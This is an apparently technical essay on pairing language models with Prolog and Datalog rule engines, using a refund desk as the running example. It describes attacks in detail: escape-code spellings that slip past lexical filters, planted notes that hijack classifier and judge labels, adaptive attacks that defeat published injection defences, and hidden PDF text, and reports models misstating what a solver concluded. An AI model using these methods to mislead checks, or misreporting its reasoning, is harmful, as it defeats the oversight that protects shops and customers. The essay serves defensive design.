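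Process isolation contains crashes and endless loops, but an isolated process can still read files and start programs if its user account has permission. *PrologMCP* says that its "lexical sandbox is not a security boundary" and lists isolation in containers as future work. It doesn't specify which file or system predicates the sandbox blocks, and the option that allows side effects is on by default.

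Lexical checks look at a program's text, and Prolog has many ways to write the same name. For example, a filter that searches for the word `approve` would miss `'\x61\pprove'(c17)`, which means `approve(c17)` because `\x61\` is an escape code for the letter a.

Other servers use different combinations of barriers. *SWI-Prolog MCP server and service* describes a server that gives a coding agent access to a Prolog prompt inside the agent's own sandbox, and tells users to make sure the agent has a sandbox. According to the README for SWI-Prolog MCP Server, swipl-mcp-server combines its list of blocked predicates with timeouts and SWI-Prolog's sandbox library, and restricts file operations to one directory.

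A refund desk should run model-written programs in a container with limited memory and processor time, no network access, and only the files they need. Prolog's own step limit doesn't stop `9^9^9`, because it is a single arithmetic operation, and its depth limit doesn't stop `repeat, fail`, which loops forever without going any deeper.

Reusing a process makes isolation harder. The server in Bogliolo's paper starts a new Prolog process for every call. Release 0.4.6 keeps one process running and reloads its workspace each time. This is faster, but requests stay separate only if the reload clears everything.

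### Loading part of a program

When a program contains a syntax error, PrologMCP loads the clauses it can and reports the rest. This helps an agent that will repair the program, but it can reverse a decision if the application goes ahead with what loaded. Suppose Acme excludes custom-made, clearance and final-sale items, and the model forgets a full stop:

```
seller_allows(C) :- sold_by(C, acme), reason(C, damaged), not excluded(C).
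excluded(C) :- custom_made(C).
excluded(C) :- clearance(C)
excluded(C) :- final_sale(C).
```

The parser reads the last two lines as one invalid clause and discards both, so the program now allows refunds on clearance and final-sale items. Prolog doesn't report `excluded` as undefined, because the clause for custom-made items loaded correctly. If the error had been in the first line instead, the desk would have refused every claim against Acme.

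It is safer to load the whole program or none of it. PrologMCP returns any error messages when it opens a session, so an application can close the session if there are errors. PrologMCP's tool for replacing a single predicate already works this way and keeps the old version if the new one doesn't compile.

A program can also be incomplete without containing a syntax error. If the model reaches its length limit just after a full stop, everything it wrote will parse, but any exclusions it hadn't yet written will be missing. In PrologMCP's experiments, the agent had the model put its program between an opening and a closing tag, and treated a missing tag as an error. This detects the truncation because the model never writes the closing tag.

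### Checking what a program can call

SWI-Prolog's sandbox library examines a goal before running it and follows every call the goal could make. The source code, by Jan Wielemaker, does roughly the following for each goal:

1. If the goal is a variable, raise an error, because it could turn into any command.
2. If the goal is a built-in predicate on the list of safe ones, or a predicate with only facts, accept it.
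3. If it is a listed predicate that runs other goals, such as `findall` or negation, check those goals.
4. Otherwise, look up its rules and check every condition in them, skipping goals it has already examined so that recursive rules don't cause an endless search.
5. If it has no rules to inspect, reject it.

For the query `seller_allows(c17)`, the library finds Acme's rule and checks each predicate in it. It accepts `sold_by`, `reason` and `days` because they are defined only by facts, and `<` because it is a listed comparison. If the model had added `halt` to the rule, the library would have rejected the query before running any of it.

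The analysis fails when it can't determine which predicate a goal will call. For example, a rule containing `reason(C, R), call(R)` runs whatever term the program has stored as the reason, so the library raises an error. This is the right response to hostile text, but it also blocks harmless programs. In *Sandbox restriction error with html//1*, a user tried to produce an HTML paragraph containing the word "hello" and got an error. A reply explained that SWI-Prolog's HTML code relies heavily on calls of this kind.

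The library protects the computer, but it doesn't distinguish the facts that matter to the shop from any others. It lets a program add and remove facts in its own module, so it accepts both `assertz(approve(c17))` and `retractall(suspicious(c17))`. But it rejects attempts to add rules or to change facts in another module. The shop should therefore keep its policy and records in a separate module and export only the predicates that sellers' rules need to read.

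Queries need the same separation. A model that translates customers' questions into queries might never change a fact, but the library also permits `clause`, which can return the text of rules. If the shop's fraud-detection rules are in the same module, a customer could use `clause` to read them.

The sandbox library doesn't limit running time either. Its list of safe predicates includes `repeat`, `sleep` and ordinary arithmetic, all of which can keep a process busy or waiting.

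### Checking rules before they run

A developer can also reject bad rules before they reach the engine. The checking code should parse the program and inspect the resulting terms, so that it recognizes different spellings of the same name.

**Variable safety** requires every variable in a rule's left-hand side, its negated conditions or its comparisons to appear in a positive condition as well. A rule from Bogliolo's introduction to Euclid-IR breaks this requirement:

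```
blocked($user) IF NOT active($user)
```

Suppose Ann is active and Bob isn't. After translation into Prolog, the query `blocked(bob)` succeeds because the engine can't prove that Bob is active. But the query `blocked($who)`, which should list all blocked users, returns nobody. The engine searches for any active user and finds Ann, so the negation fails. Putting `registered($user) AND` before the negation fixes the rule, because the engine then binds `$user` to a particular user before checking whether that user is active.

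To check **stratification**, the code can draw the arrows between predicates used earlier to find safe fallbacks, and reject any program with a loop that contains a minus sign. It has to check the model's rules together with the shop's. Suppose the shop keeps its rule about flagged claims, and the model adds a rule that a customer is regular if the claim isn't suspicious:

```
suspicious(C) :- flagged(C), not regular_customer(C).
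regular_customer(C) :- not suspicious(C).
```

The two rules form a loop only when combined. On a flagged claim, they make Prolog run forever, while an answer set solver finds two solutions, one in which the claim is suspicious and one in which the customer is regular.

Plain Datalog programs always terminate, but they may take too long. With k constants, a predicate with n arguments can have up to kⁿ facts, so 1,000 constants and three arguments allow a billion facts. Euclid-IR doesn't guarantee termination because its `is` operator can calculate new numbers. For example, the rule `n($x) IF n($y) AND $x is $y + 1` can generate them forever. Only the depth and time limits stop the search for rules like this one, although Bogliolo says that every query has a finite proof.

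For refunds, the most important check restricts which predicates the model may define. An allow-list is safer than only forbidding `approve`, because a rule such as `cleared(C) :- claim(C)` would still remove one of the conditions for approval. The shop can accept only clauses for `seller_allows` with exactly one argument and for helper predicates, which its code renames with a prefix, as in `acme_excluded`. This also rejects directives and clauses for `term_expansion`, which lets SWI-Prolog programs rewrite other clauses during loading. A second allow-list can control which predicates the rules may read.

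The shop's code should also add the condition `sold_by(C, acme)` itself. If the code builds the rule as a term instead of pasting text, any "or" in the model's conditions stays within those conditions, so the rule can't apply to another seller's goods.

### Following untrusted data through a program

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data can reach an operation where it could do harm. DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* applies it to programs in DML, a Prolog-based language for controlling AI agents. The developer describes an agent in prose, DeepClause compiles the description into DML, and the analyser examines the program before it runs.

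The analyser marks parameters, user input and model output as tainted. If a tainted value goes into a string operation or an assignment, the analyser marks the result as tainted too, and it repeats this until it finds no new tainted values. It then warns if tainted data reaches the agent's system prompt, the conversation history that a later model call will read, or a tool that executes code. Prolog's pattern matching keeps the analyser to about 200 lines.

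DeepClause acknowledges that the analyser examines each clause separately, so it can miss data that passes from one predicate to another:

```
agent_main :- input("What should I run?", X), run(X).
run(Y) :- exec(vm_exec(code: Y), _).
```

In the first clause, X is tainted but goes only to `run`, which isn't dangerous in itself. In the second, Y reaches a tool that executes code, but nothing in that clause marks Y as tainted.

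The analyser also doesn't recognise sanitisation, so it keeps warning about a value after the program has checked it. Developers can't set different policies for different agents. Its rules trigger a warning for any agent that adds a user's message to its history and then calls a model, including the simple coding assistant that DeepClause uses as its first example. Developers may learn to ignore a warning that appears so often. DeepClause can also ask a language model to review the code and the warnings, but that model might overlook a problem or follow an instruction hidden in the code. The post doesn't report how many dangerous flows either method catches.

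### Rules that run safely but mean the wrong thing

If the model writes `D < 41` instead of `D < 15`, Acme's rule passes every check described so far. It terminates and calls only permitted predicates, but it gives customers 40 days to report damage.

*PrologMCP* measured how often models translate text correctly. Its test used 400 short texts containing facts and rules about people or animals, each with a true-or-false question. A harder set had 200 texts on which ordinary negation as failure would give the wrong answer or run forever:

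| Method | 400 general texts | 200 harder texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 98.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing Prolog | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 76.2% | Not tested |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 99.8% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 writing Prolog | 100% | 99% |

In this benchmark, "not" in a rule refers only to the facts stated at the start, even if other rules imply something different. With ordinary negation, 6 of the 400 general texts would have produced a wrong answer and 15 would have run forever. The models had a lot of help, because the prompt explained exactly how to express this meaning of "not" in Prolog and gave examples. A seller's terms don't come with such instructions. *A Python MCP server for exposing Prolog to LLM agents* adds that the task needed only short and very simple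 code, and attributes GPT-4.1's few errors to valid Prolog that didn't follow the unusual meaning of "not".

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes a way to make errors in autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into logic, less dangerous. The requirement for a formula depends on its use, and it doesn't have to match the intended meaning exactly. A formula that the shop enforces should be *sufficient*, meaning that Acme's terms allow every claim that satisfies it, but it may be too strict. A formula that the shop relies on as an assumption should be *necessary*, meaning that every claim the terms allow satisfies it, but it may be too loose.

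Suppose Acme's terms promise refunds for damage reported "promptly", and a model proposes three formulas:

- **A:** The item is damaged and the customer reported it within 7 days.
- **B:** The item is damaged and the customer reported it within 14 days.
- **C:** The item is damaged.

A solver proves that A implies B and B implies C. An entailment graph records these relations, with an arrow from each stronger formula to each weaker one. The search then uses a language model to judge what the terms mean.

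The search for a formula to enforce starts with A and tries to loosen it. The judge first checks only the claims that B would add, which are those reported between day 8 and day 14. If the judge finds that the terms cover them, the search moves to B, and the judge checks claims for damage reported after day 14. If the judge finds that the terms don't cover those claims, the search stops and the shop enforces B.

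The search for a formula to rely on starts with C and tries to tighten it. The judge checks whether the terms guarantee that every damaged item they cover was reported within 14 days. If the judge can't confirm this, the search keeps C. The shop can then assume that every refund Acme owes involves damage. Claims for damage reported after day 14 satisfy C but not B, so the shop should ask Acme about them.

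In symbols, let u be the stronger formula, v the weaker one, s the statement and *ctx* the relevant background. The judge has to decide whether

(v ∧ ¬u) ∧ *ctx* ⊨ s when loosening, and s ∧ *ctx* ⊨ (v → u) when tightening,

where ⊨ means "implies".

Acar and Goldweber prove that the results are safe if the judge is sound, meaning that every implication it accepts is true. If the judge rejects a true implication, the search stops early and the shop enforces a stricter formula than necessary. The list of candidates can omit the right formula, but the proof assumes that some formula faithfully captures the statement and its background, and that the implications the judge accepts hold for that formula. No proof can establish these assumptions for ordinary language, so if the judge consistently misreads "promptly", the guarantee applies to the misread meaning.

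They tested the method on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. In 44 cases, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. An expert assessed the other 20, using trial deployments to confirm what each rule allowed:

| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common formula | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
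| Model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same judge, asked about each whole formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One rule required logging for all methods in a web interface. Seven of the ten candidate formulas accepted an interface with no methods configured, which the expert considered a violation. Four of those seven were equivalent and formed the largest group, so majority voting chose an unsafe reading. The graph search found that the candidates disagreed about missing methods and kept the stricter formula.

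The comparison in the last row suggests that the narrower questions help, since the judge was the same model. Acar and Goldweber also used a solver to check 30 implications that the judge had accepted. The solver confirmed 22, found one false and couldn't decide seven.

In a larger test of 152 statements, a model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three cases the judge had made a mistake, and in the other ten no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions, which gives 149 safe results, or 98.0%. But their implementation doesn't first check whether the strongest candidates are sufficient, and when none is, it can return an unsafe formula. Counting the ten as failures lowers the figure to 139, or 91.4%. It could be lower still, because nobody inspected the unflagged formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed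 the candidates, judged the implications and flagged the suspect results, so one misreading could affect all three steps.

A seller could hide an instruction in refund terms to deceive the judge, which nobody tried to do with the cloud rules. A single false acceptance can make the result unsafe. But sellers' terms change far less often than customers' emails arrive, so a clerk can review each translated rule before the shop uses it. The graph helps by showing the clerk specific cases, such as damage reported on day 15, instead of a page of logic.

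## Well-formed facts that are false

A clerk can review a few sellers' terms by hand, but not every email that reaches a busy refund desk. Suppose a customer sends this one:

```
My teapot arrived damaged. The spout is chipped. I paid 150 for it
and would like a refund.
```

The teapot is intact, but the model returns `damaged`, 150 and false, which is a fair reading of the email. `parse_claim` accepts the record, lexical anchoring finds "damaged" and 150 in the text, and the shop's records confirm the order and the price. The engine then approves the claim, even under the stricter rule that requires `cleared(c17)`.

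Here `reason(c17, damaged)` is well-formed but false. It passes every check of syntax, type and vocabulary, and the shop pays 150 for a chip that doesn't exist. A misreading or a planted instruction could produce the same record.

### Why filtering the output can't solve this

Suppose the shop adds a filter that accepts or rejects the model's record. A customer whose spout really is chipped produces the same three values as the customer who lied. The filter receives only those values, so it must treat the two claims alike, however sophisticated it is.

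Suppose 100 claims produce this exact record and 4 of them are false. If the filter accepts the record, the shop pays out 600 by mistake, while rejecting it turns away 96 honest customers. Rejecting half of the claims at random would, on average, halve the loss but turn away 48 honest customers.

Output filters work well when an output is wrong in every case. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures as it tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but application code that checked each response before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That code could block every response containing a secret, but a filter can't block every `damaged` because it is the right answer to many emails. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the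 same point about models that sort text into categories in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. In a hijack, planted text changes the label to one the attacker chose, and a filter for permitted labels doesn't help because "a hijacked answer is an allowed label".

The filter could also use the model's confidence. Yao and colleagues tested this with three language models that sorted news articles into four topics. In their main test, a planted note that presented a false topic as verified changed the label in 23% to 60% of cases. The models were usually less confident in these hijacked answers than in normal ones. But they were almost certain of most normal answers, so a low-confidence alarm that goes off for only about 5% of normal answers can catch only the least confident hijacked ones. Across two tests, the alarm missed 36% to 73% of hijacked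 answers.

The attack became much more effective with one added sentence that called the false label certain. It then changed between 99% and 100% of labels in the main test, and the alarm missed 95% to 100% of the hijacks across both tests. The attacker didn't need to query the model to write that sentence. Confidence is even less useful against the customer with the intact teapot, because the email does report damage and the model should be confident that it does.

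### Giving the filter the email

If the filter also receives the email, it can detect that the first model turned "the box was crushed but the teapot is fine" into `damaged`. However, the same untrusted text can also mislead the filter.

Some lies cannot be detected from the email alone. If an honest customer and a dishonest one write the same sentence about a chipped spout, any filter that receives only the email must treat them alike, and so must a filter on the record. To tell them apart, the shop needs other evidence, such as its own trusted records.

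A person and a model may also receive different text from the same attachment. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDFs whose visible page differs from the text that software extracts for a model, and *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem in Office documents. A clerk could open an invoice and see 50 while the model receives 150. The text planted in the PDFs consists of ordinary false claims, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. A second model that reads an image of the page should catch some of these differences, because the image shows what the clerk would see.

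Having a second model read the emails can be useful even if that model is imperfect. Most emails aren't attacks, and the second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on model judges that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and recommends comparing the verdicts of several models to detect misleading content. How much this helps depends on how often the models misread text and whether they misread the same text.

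### How often models misread honest text

Unintended errors are common when the rules or the case are complicated. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. In one version of the test, a model reads the rules and a case and writes a Prolog program for both, which SWI-Prolog then runs. In another, the model answers directly.

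They tested eight general-purpose models from 2025 on 251 of the hardest cases. The best score on tax calculations was 44.4%, and the best macro F1 on housing law was about 47%. The best score on baggage fees was 90.8%, with examples in the prompt. In many of the failures, the program ran normally but returned a wrong answer, so an application would have had no error to catch.

Dou and colleagues then examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In the tax calculations, 42% of these failures came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts when the prompt contained examples, and 52% when it didn't. The models typically got a person's filing status wrong or misjudged who counted as a dependant. The hard tax cases averaged only 89 tokens, roughly the length of a customer's email. In housing law, over 93% of the failures came from choosing the wrong rule or misinterpreting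 one. A refund desk avoids these errors by writing its own rules.

These figures overstate the error a shop should expect, because the researchers picked the cases for their difficulty. With only 35 hard tax cases, the best score is also uncertain by about 16 points either way.

Asking narrower questions reduces errors. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, convert a written policy into a program that resembles the refund desk. Small models answer narrow questions, which Mazza and Levi call predicates, and Python code combines the answers into a verdict. The conversion works as follows:

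1. Claude Opus 4.8 starts with the whole policy as a single question and looks at where a small model gets it wrong.
2. It splits or rewords the questions and revises the code.
3. Further instances of Claude write new cases on which the program may depart from the policy.
4. A "teacher", also Claude, labels each new case by applying the full policy. The case joins the training set only if this label matches the one its writer intended.
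5. The process repeats until the program gets 98% of the training cases right or has gone through eight rounds.

They tested the programs on four tasks. One was to audit an automated critic of fitness messages, and another was to judge whether a support agent had escalated a complaint when it should. The others were to check a research plan inside a very long record and to work out which items on a financial dashboard a user meant:

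| Task | GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SCOPE | GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the critic | 60% | 85% | 78% | 94% |
| Escalation | 56% | 82% | 91% | 89% |
| Research plan | 59% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Dashboard items | 38% | 78% | 89% | 82% |

The last row measures the overlap between the chosen items and the correct ones. Dividing up the policy brought cheap models close to an expensive one, but the best score in each row is 6 to 11 points short of perfect. Deciding whether an email reports damage is probably easier than most of these tasks, though a shop should measure accuracy on its own emails.

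The SCOPE programs also gave more consistent answers. Over five runs on the dashboard task, two open models running them changed their answer on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro working from the whole policy. Consistency makes a decision easier to audit, but a program can misread the same email the same way every time. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the teacher interprets the policy.

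In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as silent mistranslation. A model turns a sentence into a formula with a different meaning, and the solver produces a valid proof about the wrong formula. They call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

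The survey found no study that measured silent mistranslation in fact-checking, but it cites one on contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, and statements about them, into logic. A solver then determined whether each clause implied the statement, contradicted it or left the question open. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% with Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

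Some of these errors were easy to detect, since 28.7% of Llama's programs were unusable. Others came from assumptions the models invented. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and obligations that the clause doesn't contain. People also found the task difficult, and two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The solver did prevent many unsupported conclusions. When Claude judged the text directly, it treated a statement that the clause left open as implied in 20.3% of the examples. With the solver, this happened in 3.9%.

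Wang and colleagues also asked the models to do the formal reasoning themselves. All five sometimes claimed that formal reasoning gave a definite answer when the solver reached none from the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% to 52.5%, although excluding the unusable programs lowers the highest figure to 28.6%. A refund desk should therefore take its decision directly from the engine, never from a model's report of it.

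### Text written to mislead a classifier or judge

An attacker can choose words that make errors far more likely than in ordinary text. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same planted text to eight systems that decide whether content is safe. One was Jev, a commercial model whose output is as restricted as the refund desk's, since it writes no text and only returns probabilities for answers the developer has defined.

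Without any injection attack, Jev detected 62% of phishing emails, compared with 77% to 81% for three general-purpose models. When planted text imitated an earlier safety verdict, Jev missed 19% to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged. The same kind of text got nothing past Jev when the task was to recognise harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev resists attack when it has a clear rule to check, but is more exposed when it has to weigh many clues. The desk's `suspicious` field requires weighing many clues.

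Llama Guard 3, a model trained only for safety checks, did worse. A single planted statement made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same statement made another specialised classifier more likely to flag the text it was checking.

Models that screen job applicants and scientific papers have shown similar weaknesses. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models on résumés and found that some kinds of manipulation succeeded more than 80% of the time, and that a defensive prompt helped only partly. In *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), planted text moved models' scores for scientific papers from rejection towards acceptance.

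Prompts can offer real protection against a fixed attack. Yao and colleagues found that a brief warning didn't stop their strongest note on the three language models. Detailed rules that marked the article as data worked much better. They cut the note's success rate to between 1% and 3% when placed in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions. When the same rules came after the question, the rate on one model was 33%. A refund desk can easily add such rules.

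However, an attacker who knows about the rules can look for wording that gets around them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence marks parts of the prompt with special delimiters, much like the rules for news articles. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adapted ones more than 95%.

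Separate detectors, which read the text and flag attacks, also failed. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against a fourth, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful texts looked like routine business messages, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

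Their attackers had large computing budgets and, in some tests, could see the detector's confidence score. A seller who hides a line in one courier report has fewer chances, but if they know which model the shop uses, they could test the line on the same model first.

### Reading the same email several times

Suppose the shop asks three models whether an email reports damage and takes the majority answer. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

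3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

The vote cuts the error rate to about one seventh. But it doesn't protect the shop from a text that leads all three models to the same false answer.

A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of emails, including 2% that mislead every model. Each model is then wrong on about 3.1% of the remaining emails, and the majority is wrong on 2.3% of all emails. Adding more models of the same kind cannot reduce the majority's error rate below 2%.

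Models' errors overlap even when nobody is attacking. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

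Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the nine models were worth about two independent ones. However many similar models joined the panel, the number couldn't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Giving more weight to the better models hardly helped. A third of the items were ones on which people themselves disagreed strongly, which lowers the accuracy figures, but the number of effective votes was similar on three other datasets.

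*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the rest, the majority answer was right only about 63% of the time. A shop can therefore benefit more from a second model by having a clerk review disagreements than by using a majority vote.

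For two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05² + φ × 0.05 × 0.95. The table shows what this means for 1,000 emails, if the shop acts only when the models agree:

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.391 | Text that deceives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 902.5 | 921 | 0 |
| They disagree, so a clerk reads the email | 95 | 58 | 0 |
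| Both wrong | 2.5 | 21 | 1,000 |

With one model, 50 of the 1,000 emails would produce an error. Adding a second model with correlated errors would reduce this to 21 and take about an hour of a clerk's time, at a minute per email. This supports using a second model to guard against accidental errors. Requiring agreement also prevented errors for the satellite records and in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks.

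Planted text can produce results close to those in the last column. In Yao and colleagues' tests, when the strongest planted note made one language model choose a false label, a second model chose the same label 99% to 100% of the time. Asking the first model again with a reworded question and reordered options never exposed the attack. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that attacks developed against one open model worked on another 50% to 63% of the time.

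Jev, a different kind of model, did much better as the second reader, choosing the same false label as the language model on only 10% to 12% of the hijacked articles. An alarm that combined disagreement with low confidence missed 22 of 192 hijacks on one language model and 23 of 193 on another. On the third, Jev disagreed with the language model on 6% of ordinary articles, so the combined alarm couldn't meet the researchers' 5% limit on false alarms. A shop with enough clerks to check the extra false alarms could accept a higher limit.

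Jev may not resist text that attackers tailor to it. *FlipJev* (2026) tested it on 12 datasets and found that common injections reversed none of its correct decisions, but an automated search found text that did. An attacker who knows that the shop uses both models could search for text that misleads both.

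## Limiting what an untrusted fact can decide

Some false facts will pass every check, so the shop also needs rules that limit the harm they can do. At the original refund desk, one email supplied the reason, the amount and the answer to whether anything was suspicious, which together were enough to release the money.

### A refund rule that limits the loss

The shop knows what each customer paid, so it doesn't need the model to report an amount. This version takes as much as possible from the shop's own records:

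```
approve(C) :- claim(C, U, O), price_paid(O, P), 50 >= P,
              not refunded(O), paid_this_year(U, T), 100 >= T + P,
              reason(C, damaged), cleared(C).
review(C)  :- claim(C, _, _), not approve(C).
```

The website creates the `claim` fact when customer U logs in and picks one of their own orders, O. The price, any earlier refund and the customer's total for the year come from the shop's database. The model supplies only `reason` and `cleared`, which the rules can use either to approve a refund of up to 50 or to leave the claim for a clerk. No rule refuses a claim, so a line that a seller hides in a courier report can at most delay a valid refund.

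The customer who lied about a teapot that cost 150 now has to convince a clerk. The engine would still pay if the same customer lied about a mug that cost 40, and it would pay for a second mug, bringing the year's total to 80. A third would bring the total to 120, so that claim would go to a clerk. One account can therefore receive at most 100 a year from false claims that no clerk reviews.

The shop can choose the cap by comparing costs. Suppose 4% of damage claims are false and a clerk's check costs 4. Checking 100 claims costs 400, while paying them all unchecked at a price of P loses 4P to false claims. Automatic payment is cheaper below a price of 100, even if clerks would catch every lie. But customers will learn where the cap is, and some will make false claims just below it. If the share of false claims doubles, the break-even price falls to 50.

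The code should process a customer's claims one at a time and record each payment before starting the next. Otherwise, if the desk handles two claims at the same moment, it may read a total of 60 for both and pay 40 on each. A customer can also open several accounts, so the shop needs a daily limit across all accounts. An attacker could use up that limit and push honest customers into the clerk's queue, but the shop would lose time rather than money.

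*Trident* (2026), which presents a design for AI agents that handle email and payments, divides the details of a payment in a similar way. In its main example, a caterer requests payment by email. The account number has to come from the vendor's record on file, so a line in the email announcing new bank details has no effect. No trusted record contains the amount, so it comes from the email, and a $5,000 cap limits the loss. The permission also expires after one payment, because several payments under the cap could together exceed it.

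### Provenance labels in rules

The new rule works because its author remembered which facts came from the email. In a larger program, it is easy to lose track. A provenance label records the sources that influenced a value, and the rules can then use it as a condition. The simplest label has two values, `trusted` and `untrusted`, and can be an extra argument of each fact:

```
order(c17, o5, trusted).
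price_paid(o5, 120, trusted).
reason(c17, damaged, untrusted).

owed(C, P, L) :- order(C, O, L1), price_paid(O, P, L2),
                 reason(C, damaged, L3), join([L1, L2, L3], L).
pay(C) :- owed(C, _, trusted).
pay(C) :- owed(C, P, untrusted), 50 >= P.
```

Here `join` returns `untrusted` if any label in its list is untrusted, and `trusted` otherwise. The query `pay(c17)` runs as follows:

1. The first `pay` rule needs a trusted `owed` fact. The engine finds order o5 and the price 120, both trusted, and the reason `damaged`, which is untrusted.
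2. `join` combines the three labels into `untrusted`, so the first rule fails.
3. The second rule accepts the untrusted label but requires a price of no more than 50. The price is 120, so the query fails and the claim goes to a clerk.
4. The clerk examines a photograph of the broken spout, and the shop's code adds `reason(c17, damaged, trusted)`.
5. All three labels can now be trusted, so the engine derives `owed(c17, 120, trusted)` and the first rule pays.

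The shop's code must attach the labels, because a model that could write them could mark its own answer as trusted. A label can also list source names, so an auditor can see that a payment depended on the email and the order database.

Negation as failure loses trust labels because an absent `suspicious` fact can't carry one. A positive fact such as `cleared(c17, untrusted)` keeps the label in the derivation.

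### FORGE

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply provenance rules to AI agents. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with links to whatever may have influenced it. Before an agent acts, a Datalog engine checks the proposed action against a policy and the graph. One policy blocks emails to outsiders that depend on both untrusted text and secret data. In the notation of the refund desk, part of it is:

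```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

Two similar rules define `has_secret`. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, v3, which contains a planted instruction to send out internal data. It then reads a confidential file, v5, and tries to send an email, v6, to an outside address. The graph contains `depends_on(v6, v3)` and `depends_on(v6, v5)`. The engine derives `tainted(v3)` and then `tainted(v6)`, and it derives `has_secret(v6)` from v5 in the same way. From these two facts about v6, it derives `deny(v6)`. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would go out.

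This guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE before taking effect and the recorded facts are accurate. An unnecessary link in the graph can block a harmless action, but a missing link is worse because the engine can't derive `tainted` and the action goes ahead.

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in four settings:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
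|---|---|---|
| Secret plans sent to an attacker | 5 of 5 trials | 0 of 5 trials |
| Unapproved requests for drug data, 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Simulated airline service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Simulated retail service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark: attacks succeeding | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

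The customer-service tests most closely resemble a refund desk. The agents had the company's written policy in their prompts whether or not FORGE was enforcing a Datalog version of it. FORGE gave the agent a reason for each blocked action so that the agent could correct its mistake. In the retail tests, a refund had to go to the original payment method or a gift card in the customer's profile, and 24 of the 153 blocked calls broke the rules on where refunds could go. FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond.

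Some rules still depended on what the customer said. An airline passenger could cancel if the records showed a business-class ticket, a booking made within 24 hours or a flight that the airline had cancelled. Insured passengers could also cancel for reasons such as illness, but the policy took the reason from the conversation, so a passenger who lied about being ill would satisfy that rule.

FORGE can also enforce limits on running totals. One policy for a coding agent adds up the lines changed since the last security scan and blocks further edits when the total exceeds 1,000. The same kind of rule could enforce the refund desk's yearly limit.

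### When labels spread too far

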